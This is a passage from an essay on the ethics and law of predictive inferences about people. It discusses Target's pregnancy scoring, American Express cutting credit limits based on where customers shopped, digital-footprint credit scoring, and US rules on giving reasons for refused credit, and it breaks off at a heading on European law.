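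Vredenburgh's position is closer to theirs than the titles suggest. She approves of how American discrimination law requires employers to justify themselves when their hiring shows a suspicious statistical pattern. She also says that an explanation is useless without a way to appeal, and that creating more ways to get a valuable good is sometimes better than explaining each refusal.

A different objection is that explanations can make decisions worse. Cordasco and Véliz, in a 2026 article in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, argue that an explanation helps people advocate for themselves only if it is reliable, meaning it tracks the truth, and verifiable, meaning others can check it. They argue that these requirements conflict with accuracy in open-ended decisions, where the decision-maker discovers the criteria along the way. For example, a theatre director casting a new play may recognise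 what a part needs only when an actor shows her. If she had to state her criteria in advance and prove she had followed them, she might rely on training and experience, which are easy to check, and choose a worse actor. Cordasco and Véliz see a similar trade-off in AI systems. They conclude that self-advocacy alone cannot support a general right to a full explanation, though legality, fairness or trust may require one in particular cases.

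Lending is less open-ended than casting. Software may have to discover which traits predict default, but the loan contract defines default, and the lender can check its estimates against who repaid. It is a factual question how much accuracy the lender would lose by using only predictors it could explain. In criminal justice, the loss may be small. Jorgensen reports a 2018 study in which a standard formula using seven facts about each defendant predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS, which can use up to 137. That result does not show how much accuracy a lender would lose.

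*Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) responds to people who put accuracy before explanation. It concludes that AI should not largely replace human decision-makers, but that these decision-makers can use even opaque systems in high-risk decisions if they can still explain their decisions.

Knowing how a program works is also different from knowing whether its decision is right. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, argue that fairness, planning and the ability to contest a decision depend more on understanding why the decision is correct than on seeing how the algorithm works. If an insurer published a rule that adds €105 for the letter A, customers would know how the rule worked but not whether it was justified.

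Most of these arguments are about explanations, whereas Jorgensen's transparency condition requires notice. A lender could list all its predictors on its website without explaining any of its decisions, and a borrower who read the list could act on it before applying. An explanation after a refusal comes too late to help with that application.

### From the state to companies and assistants

Jorgensen says that the right, as she interprets it, has a content specific to criminal law, though she allows that a similar moral claim may exist in less formal dealings. She also accepts that secret predictors may be permissible in many administrative decisions. Punishment is special because it condemns people, can take away their liberty, and applies to them whether they like it or not. Insurance, by contrast, exists partly to cover misfortunes nobody chose, and an insurer that followed the control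 condition could not price life insurance by age.

The burdens condition is easier to apply to a company, and it would be demanding. In the invented lending example, people with the trait pay more, and get nothing in return, so that everyone else can pay slightly less. The result would be different if the lender would have refused them without the predictor, because using it would then have got them a loan.

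Hart's essay offers another way to extend the idea to private dealings, by comparing criminal excuses with the conditions, such as mistake or coercion, that can invalidate a will, a contract or a marriage. The law provides for such transactions so that people can carry out their own choices, and a mistake can defeat that purpose. A driver who buys a car in a hard-to-see colour, without knowing that the colour will raise his premium, could not take that cost into account. Hart added that a person's own mistake often does not release him from a bargain if the other party honestly took him at his word. An insurer that knows its customers are unaware of the colour rule has a weaker claim to that protection. Its best reply is that the driver sees the full premium before he signs, whatever produced it, and can go elsewhere.

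That reply is weaker when he has no alternative. Vredenburgh counts private institutions as non-voluntary when they distribute goods that people cannot reasonably do without, such as credit where people need it to pay for education. Compulsory car insurance plausibly qualifies too. But the right she defends does not apply when the stakes are low, and €105 a year may be a minor cost for many drivers. She would also accept less detailed explanations where banks use a variety of scoring models, because each model then matters less. American credit law requires lenders to give reasons for every adverse decision, and she considers this appropriate because one credit decision usually matters more than one job application.

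Lazar's *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* applies to companies for a different reason. He defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options or attitudes without their being able to do the same in return, and he says companies that use AI to assess credit or price insurance have it. He argues that such power should follow clear rules that people know in advance, and that the political community must be able to check whether it does. These companies therefore owe explanations to the public as well as to the customer, even if the customer could have gone elsewhere. Lazar exempts decisions that are properly one's own, such as some choices about personal relationships, but that exemption would hardly cover a large insurer's prices.

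These arguments apply less well to an assistant that someone has chosen. Alice can stop using hers, and an answer that suits her badly is not a punishment. Vredenburgh's right would seldom apply unless Alice's employer required her to use the assistant, or she could not realistically manage without one. Still, she chose it without knowing what it would infer, and rival assistants may infer the same things. Lazar's definition of power, however, covers a provider that shapes what its users believe. And if the provider passed a conclusion about Alice's health to an insurer, she could pay more for insurance because of an email she once wrote to her manager, and changing assistants would no longer protect her.

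### Does foresight matter apart from control?

Foresight might matter only because it helps people avoid a bad result. We can test this idea with two familiar predictors. People can foresee that their age will be used, but they cannot change it. In van Bekkum's example of a car colour that is hard to see, drivers could avoid the colour if they knew it mattered.

Foresight is valuable even when the predictor is age, which nobody can change. A 35-year-old who knows that life insurance gets more expensive with age can buy it now, save money instead, compare insurers, or campaign for a law against pricing by age. These options give her some control, though not over her age, and a condition based only on whether people can change the predictor leaves them out. However, foresight does not make the pricing fair. An insurer that openly charged people more because of their ethnicity would still wrong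 them.

The driver whose car was hard to see had control over the surcharge only in a weak sense. He could have bought a white car, but he would have avoided the surcharge by luck, because he didn't know about the rule. Jorgensen therefore requires that people be able to avoid a predictor intentionally, which they can do only if they know about it. On this view, foresight is part of control, and it has to come early enough to affect the choice. If the insurer disclosed the rule when the driver applied for a policy, he could look for another insurer, but he would already own the car.

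To show that foresight matters in itself, one must explain why it is valuable even to a person who could do nothing with it. Lazar comes closest, arguing that people who cannot tell whether the powerful are treating them as equals do not have an equal relationship with them, even if the powerful follow every rule. This gives knowledge a value beyond its usefulness. But the public can often check how a company used its power afterwards, so the argument does not establish that each person must be able to foresee each inference. The case for foresight is stronger where people could have used it to change their conduct, make plans or choose another company.

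Disclosure can also make people less free. If a lender announces that it considers where people shop or when they fill in forms, borrowers have a reason to change those habits to get better terms. Jorgensen cites the legal scholar Barbara Underwood, who argued in 1979 that respect for autonomy counts against using predictors based on behaviour that people generally regard as private, even if they can control it. A borrower who knew that the lender looked at her shopping could anticipate the effect on her interest rate, but she would have to choose between shopping where she liked and paying less interest.

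## Can an inference wrong someone before anyone acts on it?

People want to foresee an inference mainly because of what it may lead to, such as a higher premium or a refused loan. Yet many people would object if a shop worked out that they were pregnant, even if it did nothing with the conclusion. Some philosophers think that drawing an inference can violate a right to privacy, or that a belief can wrong the person it is about. Others think that only conduct can wrong anyone.

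### What Target did

*How Companies Learn Your Secrets* (Duhigg, 2012), published in the *New York Times Magazine*, describes the best-known case, a project at the American retailer Target. In 2002 two marketers asked Andrew Pole, a statistician there, whether he could identify pregnant customers, even those who did not want the company to know. New parents change their shopping habits, and Target wanted to reach them before its competitors learned of the baby from public birth records.

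Pole started with Target's baby-shower registry, where women had volunteered their due dates, and looked at how their purchases changed as the date approached. For example, they bought more unscented lotion around the start of the second trimester. He found about 25 products that, analyzed together, let him give each shopper a pregnancy score and estimate her due date. He then ran the program on every regular female shopper in Target's national database and got a list of tens of thousands of women who were probably pregnant.

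This part of the story is fairly well documented. Pole himself described the work to Duhigg and had already presented it at a conference in 2010, according to Machine Learning Times' *Did Target Really Predict a Teen's Pregnancy?*

The famous anecdote has much weaker support. A man supposedly complained at a store outside Minneapolis that Target had sent his high-school-aged daughter coupons for baby clothes and cribs. When the manager rang to apologise, the father admitted that she was pregnant. Duhigg's source was one unnamed employee who took part in the conversation, and nothing in the article shows that Pole's program had selected the girl. Target told Duhigg that almost all of his statements contained inaccuracies, but would not identify any.

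Eric Siegel, who ran the conference and introduced Duhigg to Pole, thinks the link between the program and the girl is unsubstantiated. He told Machine Learning Times that she may have been put in the wrong mailing group by accident. He added that her father probably would not have noticed the baby advertisements, because Target disguised them by mixing them with unrelated ones. Siegel has a professional interest in defending this kind of analysis, and his second point holds only if Target was already disguising the advertisements, which Duhigg's article does not establish.

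Even if the story is true, it doesn't show how accurate Target's program was. *Target didn't figure out a teen girl was pregnant before her father did* (2020), a blog post that the AI Incident Database republished, points out that coupons sent at random would also reach some pregnant teenagers. Duhigg doesn't report how many pregnant customers the program found or how many women it flagged wrongly. The only probability he gives, 87%, is for Jenny Ward, a shopper whom a Target employee made up as an example. Later versions of the story added details. Harvard's *Target Using Predictive Analytics to Increase Value Capture* says the girl was 16, though Duhigg never gives her age, and the AI Incident Database's *Target pregnancy prediction algorithm* moves the family to Atlanta, where the fictional Jenny lives.

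Suppose Jenny buys cocoa-butter lotion, zinc and magnesium supplements, a bright blue rug and a purse big enough to hold nappies. She has told nobody that she might be pregnant, but the shop calculates from these purchases that there is an 87% chance she is.

### The Inference Principle

Mainz (2022), in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, argues that the calculation does not violate Jenny's right to privacy if the shop came by its information legitimately. His Inference Principle holds that anyone who obtains information legitimately may infer anything from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. In Jenny's case, the reasoning would run as follows:

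1. Jenny bought this combination of products.
2. Women who buy this combination are very likely to be pregnant.
3. Jenny is therefore very likely to be pregnant.

Jenny gave the shop the first fact by shopping there, and the shop learned the second from its registry. Under Mainz's principle, the shop may conclude that she is pregnant, even though she did not know about the pattern and wanted to keep her pregnancy secret.

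In one of Mainz's examples, Smith tells Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis, without realising that this means his kidneys are not working properly. It is hard to see how Tom wrongs Smith by making that inference. In another, Jones tells his neighbour Tim, a data scientist, about his pickup truck. Tim trains a model on public data, discovers that owners of that truck tend to vote Republican, and concludes that Jones probably does too, which is something Jones would rather Tim didn't know.

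Mainz supports the principle by comparing it with Robert Nozick's theory of property, on which a distribution of goods is just if it arose from a just one by just steps. If every step towards a conclusion about Jenny was legitimate, he argues, it is difficult to see where a wrong could have entered. He also relies on the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who held that we can violate someone's privacy by looking or listening but never simply by knowing something. One reason for this view, given in *The impossibility of a moral right to privacy*, is that acquiring information happens in a person's mind and is not an action, so people can have rights against the means others use to get information and against what they do with it, but not against their having it.

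In the comparison with Nozick, Mainz assumes what needs to be proved, because the inference is itself one of the steps. Anyone who thinks Jenny has a claim against the shop will say that this step is illegitimate. Thomson's point is stronger, and it applies to a cashier who sees Jenny's basket and cannot help guessing. It applies less well to Target, which could have chosen not to build the program and run it on every regular female shopper. Mainz would answer that these actions were innocent, like Tim's.

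The weakest part of the principle is its condition that the information be legitimately obtained. Mainz declines to say what this requires. In a footnote he considers a version of the dialysis case in which Tom asks his questions in order to draw the conclusion, knowing that Smith does not expect him to draw it and would not want him to. Mainz accepts that Tom might then have got his information by deception, in which case the principle would not apply. That could exclude much commercial data. Target had been recording purchases for decades before the marketers approached Pole, which counts in its favour. But a shop that goes on recording them partly to detect pregnancies, and expects some customers to mind, is rather like Tom in the footnote.

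Even if Jenny had bought nothing, the shop could conclude from her partner's purchases of lotion and supplements that someone in the household was pregnant. Mainz discusses a similar case in which Facebook infers the politics of people without accounts from the politics of their friends. He sees no violation, because we all draw conclusions about people from the company they keep. But he allows that Facebook may have used illegitimate means to learn who their friends were, by importing users' contacts without asking those contacts.

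### A right that people have not waived

*Privacy Rights and Public Information* (Rumbold and Wilson, 2018) defends the opposite view. It begins with Radar, an app that the suicide-prevention charity Samaritans launched in 2014. The app scanned public tweets for signs of distress and alerted people who followed the writer, without telling the writer. Samaritans maintained that privacy was not an issue because the tweets were public. The charity shut the app down after nine days, following an outcry.

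Rumbold and Wilson adopt Andrei Marmor's view that privacy protects a reasonable measure of control over how we present ourselves to different people. They argue that we keep a right until we intentionally waive it. Someone who absent-mindedly leaves the keys in her car has not given the car away. So a person who reveals one fact, unaware that it discloses another she wants to keep private, retains her right to privacy over the second.

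Rumbold and Wilson's main example is Annabel, a famous actress who posts her DNA online to encourage people to donate theirs for research. She does not realise that an expert could use it to identify a rare genetic disorder she has kept secret. Brian, a researcher, finds the disorder and goes to the newspapers. Rumbold and Wilson say he violates her right to privacy. They also think that just trying to deduce the disorder would infringe that right, even if the person who did so told nobody. They accept that Sherlock Holmes would infringe it too if he worked out the disorder from her conversation at a party.

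Rumbold and Wilson soften this conclusion in several ways. People have no duty to avoid inferences they cannot help drawing, such as realising from a friend's cooking that he did not spend the summer training as a chef. Other considerations can justify infringing the right to privacy, as when a detective looks into a suspect's private life. And the duty covers only facts that one has reason to think the person wanted to keep private. They would therefore allow researchers to detect flu from tweets, since people who tweet about their cold symptoms seldom mind others knowing, but not suicidal thoughts. An unannounced pregnancy seems closer to the second case. Target could hardly have claimed ignorance, since its marketers had asked about women who did not want the company to know.

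Mainz replies that a person can waive a right unintentionally if consent depends on what one communicates. He adds that many people now know that companies draw inferences from what they share online. But people can know this and still not foresee a particular inference. The participants in Wang and colleagues' experiment knew that they were looking for hidden inferences and still did little better than chance. By putting lotion in her basket, Jenny communicates that she wants to buy it, but this is hard to interpret as consent to an inference about whether she is pregnant.

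He also objects that the duty would be absurdly demanding. If Tim already knew how truck owners vote, and knew that he could not stop himself from inferring how Jones votes, he would have to look away from Jones's driveway and put his fingers in his ears when Jones talked about the truck. This is a good objection to imposing the duty on neighbours, but a much weaker one to imposing it on a shop, which can avoid learning who is pregnant by not building a program to find out.

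The larger difficulty for Rumbold and Wilson is that even if Jenny never waived her right to privacy and so still has it, it does not follow that the right ever covered inference. Breaking into a safe to look at her medical records would plainly violate it, but the dispute is over whether deducing the same fact from her shopping does too. The example of Brian does not settle this, because he told the newspapers, and we may object to that rather than to the inference. Holmes tells no one, so his case is a better test, and Rumbold and Wilson admit that their own conclusion about it is surprising.

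### A flow with no sender

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity holds that information is used properly when its flow fits the norms of the setting in which it moves. As Rumbold and Wilson summarise the theory, these norms depend on the type of information, the roles of its subject, sender and recipient, and the principles under which it passes from sender to recipient. The same information can therefore be appropriate to share with a midwife but not with an employer, and privacy norms apply in public places too.

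The theory works smoothly if Jenny joins the baby registry. It works less well if the shop infers her pregnancy.

| | Jenny joins the registry | The shop scores her purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Jenny | Jenny |
| Sender | Jenny | Nobody |
| Recipient | The shop and her guests | The shop |
| Type of information | Her due date | Her probable pregnancy |
| Rule of transmission | She volunteers it so that guests can buy presents | None |

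Jenny would mind the change in the type of information, from shopping to health. If we treat her purchases as the only flow, we leave out that change. She then has no complaint, because she sent the purchase information to the shop in the ordinary way, and the result matches Mainz's.

A more promising approach is to treat the shop's analysts as the sender and its marketers as the recipient. Every parameter then has a value, and we can ask whether the norms of shopping allow marketers to learn of a pregnancy from anyone but the customer. Those norms probably don't, since people generally expect to choose whom they tell and when. The women on the registry may also have a complaint, because they gave their due dates to receive presents and the shop used those dates to detect other women's pregnancies.

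Relying on norms has two problems. If every shop scored its customers and everyone knew it, the norms might come to permit scoring, and Jenny's objection would lapse even though her own situation hadn't changed. Norms also differ between groups. Rumbold and Wilson, whose theory has a similar problem, give the example of a photograph showing an Orthodox Jewish woman's hair, which she may regard as private and her English neighbours may not. A shop that goes by what most of its millions of customers expect will misjudge some of the others.

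### Beliefs that wrong

*Doxastic Wronging* (Basu and Schroeder, 2018) argues that a belief can itself wrong the person it is about, apart from how the believer formed it or what it leads to. Basu and Schroeder imagine an alcoholic who has been sober for eight months and comes home from a reception where someone spilled wine on his sleeve. His wife smells it, and he can see that she thinks he has been drinking. She could apologise for the look on her face, or for not asking first, but the apology would feel incomplete if she still believed he had been drinking. They conclude that he wants an apology for the belief.

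A natural objection is that a belief cannot wrong anyone if the evidence supports it. Basu and Schroeder agree that a justified belief never wrongs anyone. In their view, moral considerations raise the amount of evidence needed to justify a belief, so the wife needs better evidence to believe that her husband has been drinking than to believe something about the weather. If she has enough, she does not wrong him. They accept that, on this account, privacy cannot be a right against other people knowing things. Oddly, this means that Jenny's complaint weakens as the shop's evidence improves, even though someone who wants to hide a pregnancy has most to fear from a program that is right.

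Schroeder (2018) narrows the claim further in *When Beliefs Wrong*, arguing that a belief wrongs someone only if it is false and diminishes her, by making her contribution as an agent out to be less than it is. One of his examples is a manager who suspects a young married applicant of wanting the job for its maternity benefits. The manager wrongs her only if he is mistaken, though even if he is right he may be at fault for believing it on thin evidence. Believing that Jenny is pregnant does not obviously diminish her, even if the belief is false, but falsely concluding that she would therefore be a less committed employee would. An employer's inference is thus more open to Schroeder's objection than a shop's.

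In *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing*, Enoch and Spectre acknowledge the intuitive appeal of such examples but deny that beliefs in themselves wrong anyone. If the wife wrongs her husband, they argue, she does so through something related to the belief, such as blaming him or failing to hear his explanation. They ask us to suppose that she does not come to believe he has been drinking, but only raises her estimate of the chance from 10% to 80%. He would be hurt in much the same way. Yet the smell of wine is evidence, and she would be ignoring it if her estimate stayed at 10%. Enoch and Spectre doubt that Basu and Schroeder's higher standard for beliefs can be extended to degrees of confidence.

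The shop's 87% score for Jenny is a degree of confidence that she is pregnant. *Belief, blame, and inquiry* (2023) defends the idea that beliefs can wrong people by arguing that forming a belief closes an inquiry, while adjusting one's confidence leaves it open. If that is right, the score cannot wrong Jenny in this way. Putting her on a list of pregnant customers comes closer to doing so, since the shop then treats the question as settled, but making the list is already acting on the inference.

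The shop also probably lacks the right kind of relationship with her. Marušić and White (2018), in *How Can Beliefs Wrong?*, argue that beliefs can wrong someone because they are among the ways people relate to one another. This helps explain why a wife's suspicion hurts more than a stranger's. A program that scores shoppers does not relate to them in that way, and with tens of thousands of names on the list, nobody at Target may ever have thought about any particular woman on it.

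### If the system stays silent

Target acted on its inferences while concealing them. After some women reacted badly to its baby mailings, the marketers advertised a lawn mower next to the nappies and put a coupon for wineglasses next to the infant clothes, so that the selection would look random. An executive told Duhigg that pregnant women used the coupons as long as they did not think the company had spied on them. People who believe that only conduct can wrong someone can therefore still condemn what Target did.

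A truly silent system would calculate Jenny's score and never use it or show it to anyone. Under Mainz's principle, this violates no privacy right if the shop obtained the data legitimately. He adds that privacy law should probably not cover such inferences. Jenny also has little to object to under contextual integrity, because the score has no recipient outside the system that produced it. The score would gain a recipient as soon as the system copied it into a customer profile that staff could open.

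Rumbold and Wilson argue that staying silent about an inference removes only part of the wrong, because the duty not to seek out a private fact is separate from the duty not to spread it. Their exception for unavoidable inferences could excuse some AI systems. An AI assistant may be unable to answer a message properly without inferring something about the writer, and it would then have a duty not to disclose what it inferred. The exception does not cover a program whose only purpose is to detect pregnancies.

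Those who think beliefs can wrong people would have to show that the silent system believes something false and demeaning about Jenny, and a bare score hardly amounts to that. But Schroeder also allows that a belief can wrong someone by creating a risk that the believer will mistreat her because of it, though he thinks very small risks make for very small wrongs. A score can create a similar risk even if it is not a belief. A shop that stores Jenny's score exposes her to the chance that it will leak, or that a later manager will sell it to an insurer or an employer. She cannot correct or dispute the score because she does not know it exists.

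Storing a score is an act by the shop, so Enoch and Spectre could object to it. Mainz could too, because Mainz's principle covers only making the inference, not storing the result. If the shop deleted the score at once, that risk would largely disappear, and of these philosophers only Rumbold and Wilson would clearly say the shop had wronged her.

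## What does a lender owe a borrower refused for an unexpected reason?

Lenders calculate scores in order to act on them. In October 2008 Kevin Johnson, who ran a marketing firm in Atlanta, learned by letter that American Express had cut his credit limit from $10,800 to $3,800 (UPI, 2009). One reason the company gave was that other customers who used their cards at places where he had recently shopped had a poor record of repaying their debts.

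Johnson told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that he had a high credit score and a perfect payment record with the company. He had used the card at Amazon, Wal-Mart, Starbucks, Federal Express and the restaurant chain Ruby Tuesday. The letter also cited his debts, repayment history and length of credit history, but he said his record on these did not justify a cut. *American Express Kept a (Very) Watchful Eye on Charges* (The New York Times, 2009) reports that the company couldn't or wouldn't tell him which purchases had counted against him. He posted the names of all the merchants online so other cardholders could compare them with their own. A representative eventually contacted him, but gave no specific explanation and did not restore his limit.

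### "Purely math"

When the press criticised American Express, a spokesperson replied that "it's purely math". The sociologist Kiviat (2021) quotes the remark in *Which Data Fairly Differentiate?* and describes predictive accuracy as a thin moral justification that is easy to challenge.

The statistics may have been sound, since people who are short of money may well shop in different places. But Robert Manning, a critic of the card industry, told The New York Times that someone who shops at a dollar store may simply be careful with money. A model given only the shop cannot distinguish a frugal customer from a struggling one. American Express had much more information, including Johnson's own repayments, and said it used hundreds of data points. It would not reveal how much the shops had added to its other data.

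American Express dropped the practice on 30 January 2009, two days after a television report on it. Cuomo and Shaylor (2009), in *'GMA' Gets Answers*, write that the company admitted shopping patterns had been a "contributing factor" in some cuts, and said it was stopping because customers found this confusing. It told The New York Times that its letters had wrongly implied that it looked at specific merchants, and that it had never kept a list of them. Either the company had given its customers a misleading reason or, if it did look at specific merchants, it had withheld the part of the reason that Johnson needed, so he had nothing he could check or act on.

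A lower limit can also make other lenders more cautious, because credit scores depend partly on how much of their available credit people use. If a borrower owes $2,700 and their limit is cut from $10,800 to $3,800, the share they use rises from 25% to 71%.

Congress asked the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, how common such practices were. For its 2010 *Report to the Congress on Reductions of Consumer Credit Limits*, the Federal Reserve surveyed 175 card issuers, including the 100 largest. Six had used details of customers' purchases, or the identity of their mortgage lender, to adjust credit limits in the previous three years. This affected about 320,000 cardholders over 25 months. By November 2009 only two issuers still did this, and it contributed to fewer than 1,900 of the roughly 340,000 cuts they made that month. Issuers said bad publicity had discouraged them from using some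 of these data.

To get these figures, the Federal Reserve had issuers review the reasons they had given customers in adverse action notices, which US law requires when a lender refuses credit or worsens its terms. This let the regulator measure a practice that no single customer could see as a whole. The figures are probably too low because a notice lists only the main reasons, and a predictor that contributed a little to many cuts might not appear in any notice.

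### Predicting default from a phone and an email address

Shopping records at least concern money, but *On the Rise of FinTechs* (Berg, Burg and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a lender could predict default from traces that people leave just by visiting a website. It covered 270,399 purchases from a German online furniture shop between October 2015 and December 2016. The shop sent the goods first and gave customers 14 days to pay, so each order was in effect a short loan. When a customer's basket exceeded €100, the shop requested a score from a credit bureau, a company that collects records of people's borrowing and repayment. The sample included only these orders.

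The researchers used ten predictors, which they called the digital footprint:

- the type of device, such as a tablet or a phone
- its operating system
- how the customer reached the site, for example through an advertisement or a price comparison site
- whether the customer's settings blocked tracking of those three things
- the time of day
- the email provider
- whether the email address contained the customer's name
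- whether it contained a number
- whether the customer typed everything in lower case
- whether the customer made a mistake in typing the email address

Customers knew they had given an email address but had little reason to think a number in it would affect their credit. Trying to avoid being tracked also became a predictor.

The gap in default rates between users of Apple's iOS and users of Android was as big as the gap between people with a median credit bureau score and people at the 80th percentile. Customers with their own name in their email address were 30% less likely to default. Customers who came from a price comparison site were roughly half as likely to default as those who clicked on a search advertisement. Berg and colleagues suggest that the device is a proxy for income and that people who click on advertisements are more prone to impulse buying. Both are plausible, but the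 lender can use the correlations even if these explanations are wrong.

The researchers compared the footprint with the bureau score using the same test as Kosinski and colleagues, this time pairing one customer who defaulted with one who paid.

| Information used | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Credit bureau score | 68.3% |
| Digital footprint | 69.6% |
| Both | 73.6% |

The two sources worked well together because they largely measured different things; their correlation was only about 10%. The footprint also worked for customers whose credit history was too short for a bureau score, who might otherwise get no credit. It ranked 72.2% of pairs correctly for this group, or 68.8% when tested on customers not used to fit the model.

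The results come from one furniture retailer and describe only customers it had accepted, because it had already used both kinds of information to turn away those with a predicted default rate above 10%. However, the footprint also predicted later changes in customers' bureau scores, which suggests that it is informative about other debts. In the published version, Berg, Burg and colleagues (2020) conclude that the footprint is as informative as bureau scores, and that using it affects who gets credit and lowers default rates.

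### What lenders use now

The evidence on what lenders use is clearer for ordinary financial records than for traces like these. Kiviat reported in 2021 that large, established lenders were quickly adopting records of rent and utility payments. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, has urged lenders to consider cash flow and other alternative data for people with criminal records whose present finances are better than their credit files suggest, according to PYMNTS's *Fed Governor Points Lenders Toward Second-Chance Borrowers*. In November 2026 the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026).

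Most borrowers would expect a missed rent payment to matter, so these records are alternative but not especially surprising. But the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer lending, observed in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) that some lenders' algorithms rely on data harvested from surveillance of consumers, some of which has no intuitive connection with repayment. It did not estimate how many lenders use such data. Berg and colleagues named several companies that had publicly said they used digital footprints in lending, including ZestFinance and Earnest in the United States and Kreditech in emerging markets, but those announcements are now at least eight years old.

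### The American duty to give reasons

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race, sex, religion and age. It also requires a lender that takes adverse action to give the applicant a statement of reasons or explain how to get one. Under Regulation B, adverse action includes refusing new credit. It also includes closing an account or making its terms worse, as in Johnson's case, unless the lender does the same to all or nearly all accounts of that kind.

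The lender must give its specific, principal reasons for the refusal, and these must accurately describe the factors it considered or scored. The CFPB provides a sample form with a checklist of common reasons. If none of them is the true reason, the lender must write in the real one rather than tick the closest. For example, a lender that considers only references from banks should tell an applicant that she has insufficient bank references, rather than insufficient credit references, so that she knows another reference from a shop won't help.

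Suppose a lender refuses a woman mainly because she mistyped her email address. Under Regulation B, it must tell her so. The official commentary requires lenders to disclose the actual reason even if the applicant may not see how it relates to her creditworthiness, but it does not require them to explain the connection. A lender can meet this duty with a true reason that baffles the applicant, as long as it is specific. The woman could type more carefully next time, but she would not learn why a typing mistake should count against her, or whether the lender had good evidence that it should.

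When a model uses hundreds of predictors, the borrower may learn little even from accurate reasons. Lenders usually list no more than four. If each predictor moved her score slightly, the four with the largest effect might account for only a small part of the result, and correcting them might not get her the loan.

A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), applies when a decision relies at least partly on a consumer report, such as a credit bureau's file. The lender must then tell the borrower which company supplied the report. If the lender used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and generally up to four key factors that lowered it. The FCRA covers employers, landlords and insurers as well as lenders, and lets people dispute errors in their files. Disclosing the factors behind a credit score does not by itself meet the lender's duty under ECOA, because the reasons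 for a low score may differ from the reasons for refusing the loan.

A refused borrower's rights can therefore depend on where the lender got a fact, and PYMNTS gives rent records as an example. If a reporting company supplied her rent history, she can find out which company and dispute a mistake. If the lender's own website recorded what phone she used, she has no report to dispute and depends on the ECOA notice. The right to correct errors would not help her much there anyway, since the website probably recorded her phone correctly.

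### Two circulars and their withdrawal

The CFPB applied these rules to algorithms in two circulars. In Circular 2022-03, it took the position that lenders must give specific reasons for a refusal, even when their models are too complex for them to identify those reasons. Under that position, a lender can't lawfully use a model for a credit decision if it can't tell why the model refused the applicant.

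CFPB Circular 2023-03 addresses credit decisions based on data that borrowers might not expect lenders to use. If a model refused someone because of his profession, the lender would probably break the law by telling him that his projected income was too low, even if it used his profession to estimate his future earnings. If a lender cut someone's credit limit because of where he shops, giving "purchasing history" as the reason would probably not be enough. The lender would likely have to specify the type of shop, its location or the kind of goods he bought. By this standard, the letter to Johnson was too vague.

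Neither circular is in force. The CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025, along with its advisory opinion on changes to existing credit accounts (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). They were among 67 documents it withdrew that day. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, advises lawyers on how to keep using the two circulars in court (NCLC, 2025).

The withdrawal left lenders' duties unchanged, because the circulars were statements of policy and imposed no duties of their own. ECOA requires lenders to give specific reasons, and Regulation B and its commentary bar them from just ticking the closest box and require them to disclose even puzzling reasons. Lenders and borrowers have lost the regulator's examples and a clear indication that it would act against a lender that used a vague phrase such as "purchasing history", but a court could still reach the same result from the regulation.

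Regulation B changed on 21 July 2026. The law firm Cooley lists three changes in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. The new rule narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying, restricts credit programmes designed for disadvantaged groups, and removes the "effects test", which had made lenders liable for unjustified indirect discrimination. None of these changes concerns adverse action notices.

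This last change makes the notices less useful. The CFPB had described them partly as a tool for detecting discrimination. A woman who learned from her notice that the lender had counted her phone against her could have argued, with the right statistics, that this excluded more applicants of her ethnicity than of others for no good business reason. Under the new rule, she would instead have to show that the lender treated her differently because of her ethnicity, and a notice that mentions only her phone is poor evidence of that.

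Opponents are challenging the rule in court. The National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued in Washington, D.C., on 27 May 2026 (Consumer Finance Monitor). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed another suit on 29 October, according to a press release from their lawyers' organisation (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

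Some states require more than federal law does. From 1 January 2027, Colorado will require banks to disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data the AI used to refuse a loan or account, and let them correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). With a complete list, Johnson could have learned whether the data included his visits to Wal-Mart, but not necessarily how much they affected the decision.

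### A reason is not yet a ground for appeal

A refused borrower may want to qualify next time, or may think the lender made a mistake. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that researchers have concentrated on the first problem and neglected the second. An applicant who wants to contest a refusal needs evidence that it was wrong, but advice to pay off a debt before reapplying assumes it was right.

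In a simplified version of their model, a lender estimates the probability that an applicant will repay, and lends if

estimated probability of repayment > threshold.

The lender's estimate of an applicant's chance of repaying can be wrong because it has false information about the applicant or because its model is inaccurate. But even with correct information and a perfect model, the lender will refuse some people who would have repaid. If it required a 95% chance of repayment, it would correctly follow its own rule by refusing every hypothetical borrower with the odd trait, even though most of them would repay.

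Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should persuade such a lender by its own standards. An applicant might show that the lender has incorrect facts about her. She might show that other models, which the data support equally well, would have approved her, so her refusal depended on an arbitrary choice of model. Or she might produce evidence the lender left out that outweighs what it used, such as ten years of loans repaid on time.

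Common explanation methods provide none of these. Suppose an explanation shows that asking for a larger loan would have improved an applicant's chances. She could reasonably suspect a fault in the model, because larger loans are usually harder to repay. But Freiesleben and colleagues show that such an explanation would establish only that the model makes a mistake somewhere among cases like hers, and it might still be right about her.

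Unexpected predictors make this worse. People can notice when a model gives income or debt a strange weight, because they have a sense of how these should affect a loan. Hardly anyone knows how much a number in an email address should matter, so a lender could get its effect badly wrong without any applicant noticing. Outsiders also cannot tell whether equally good models would score the same person differently unless the lender tests several and reports the results, which it has little incentive to do. Of the three kinds of evidence, facts that the lender overlooked are the easiest for an applicant to supply, but they help only if someone at the lender reads them.

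### European law on automated refusals

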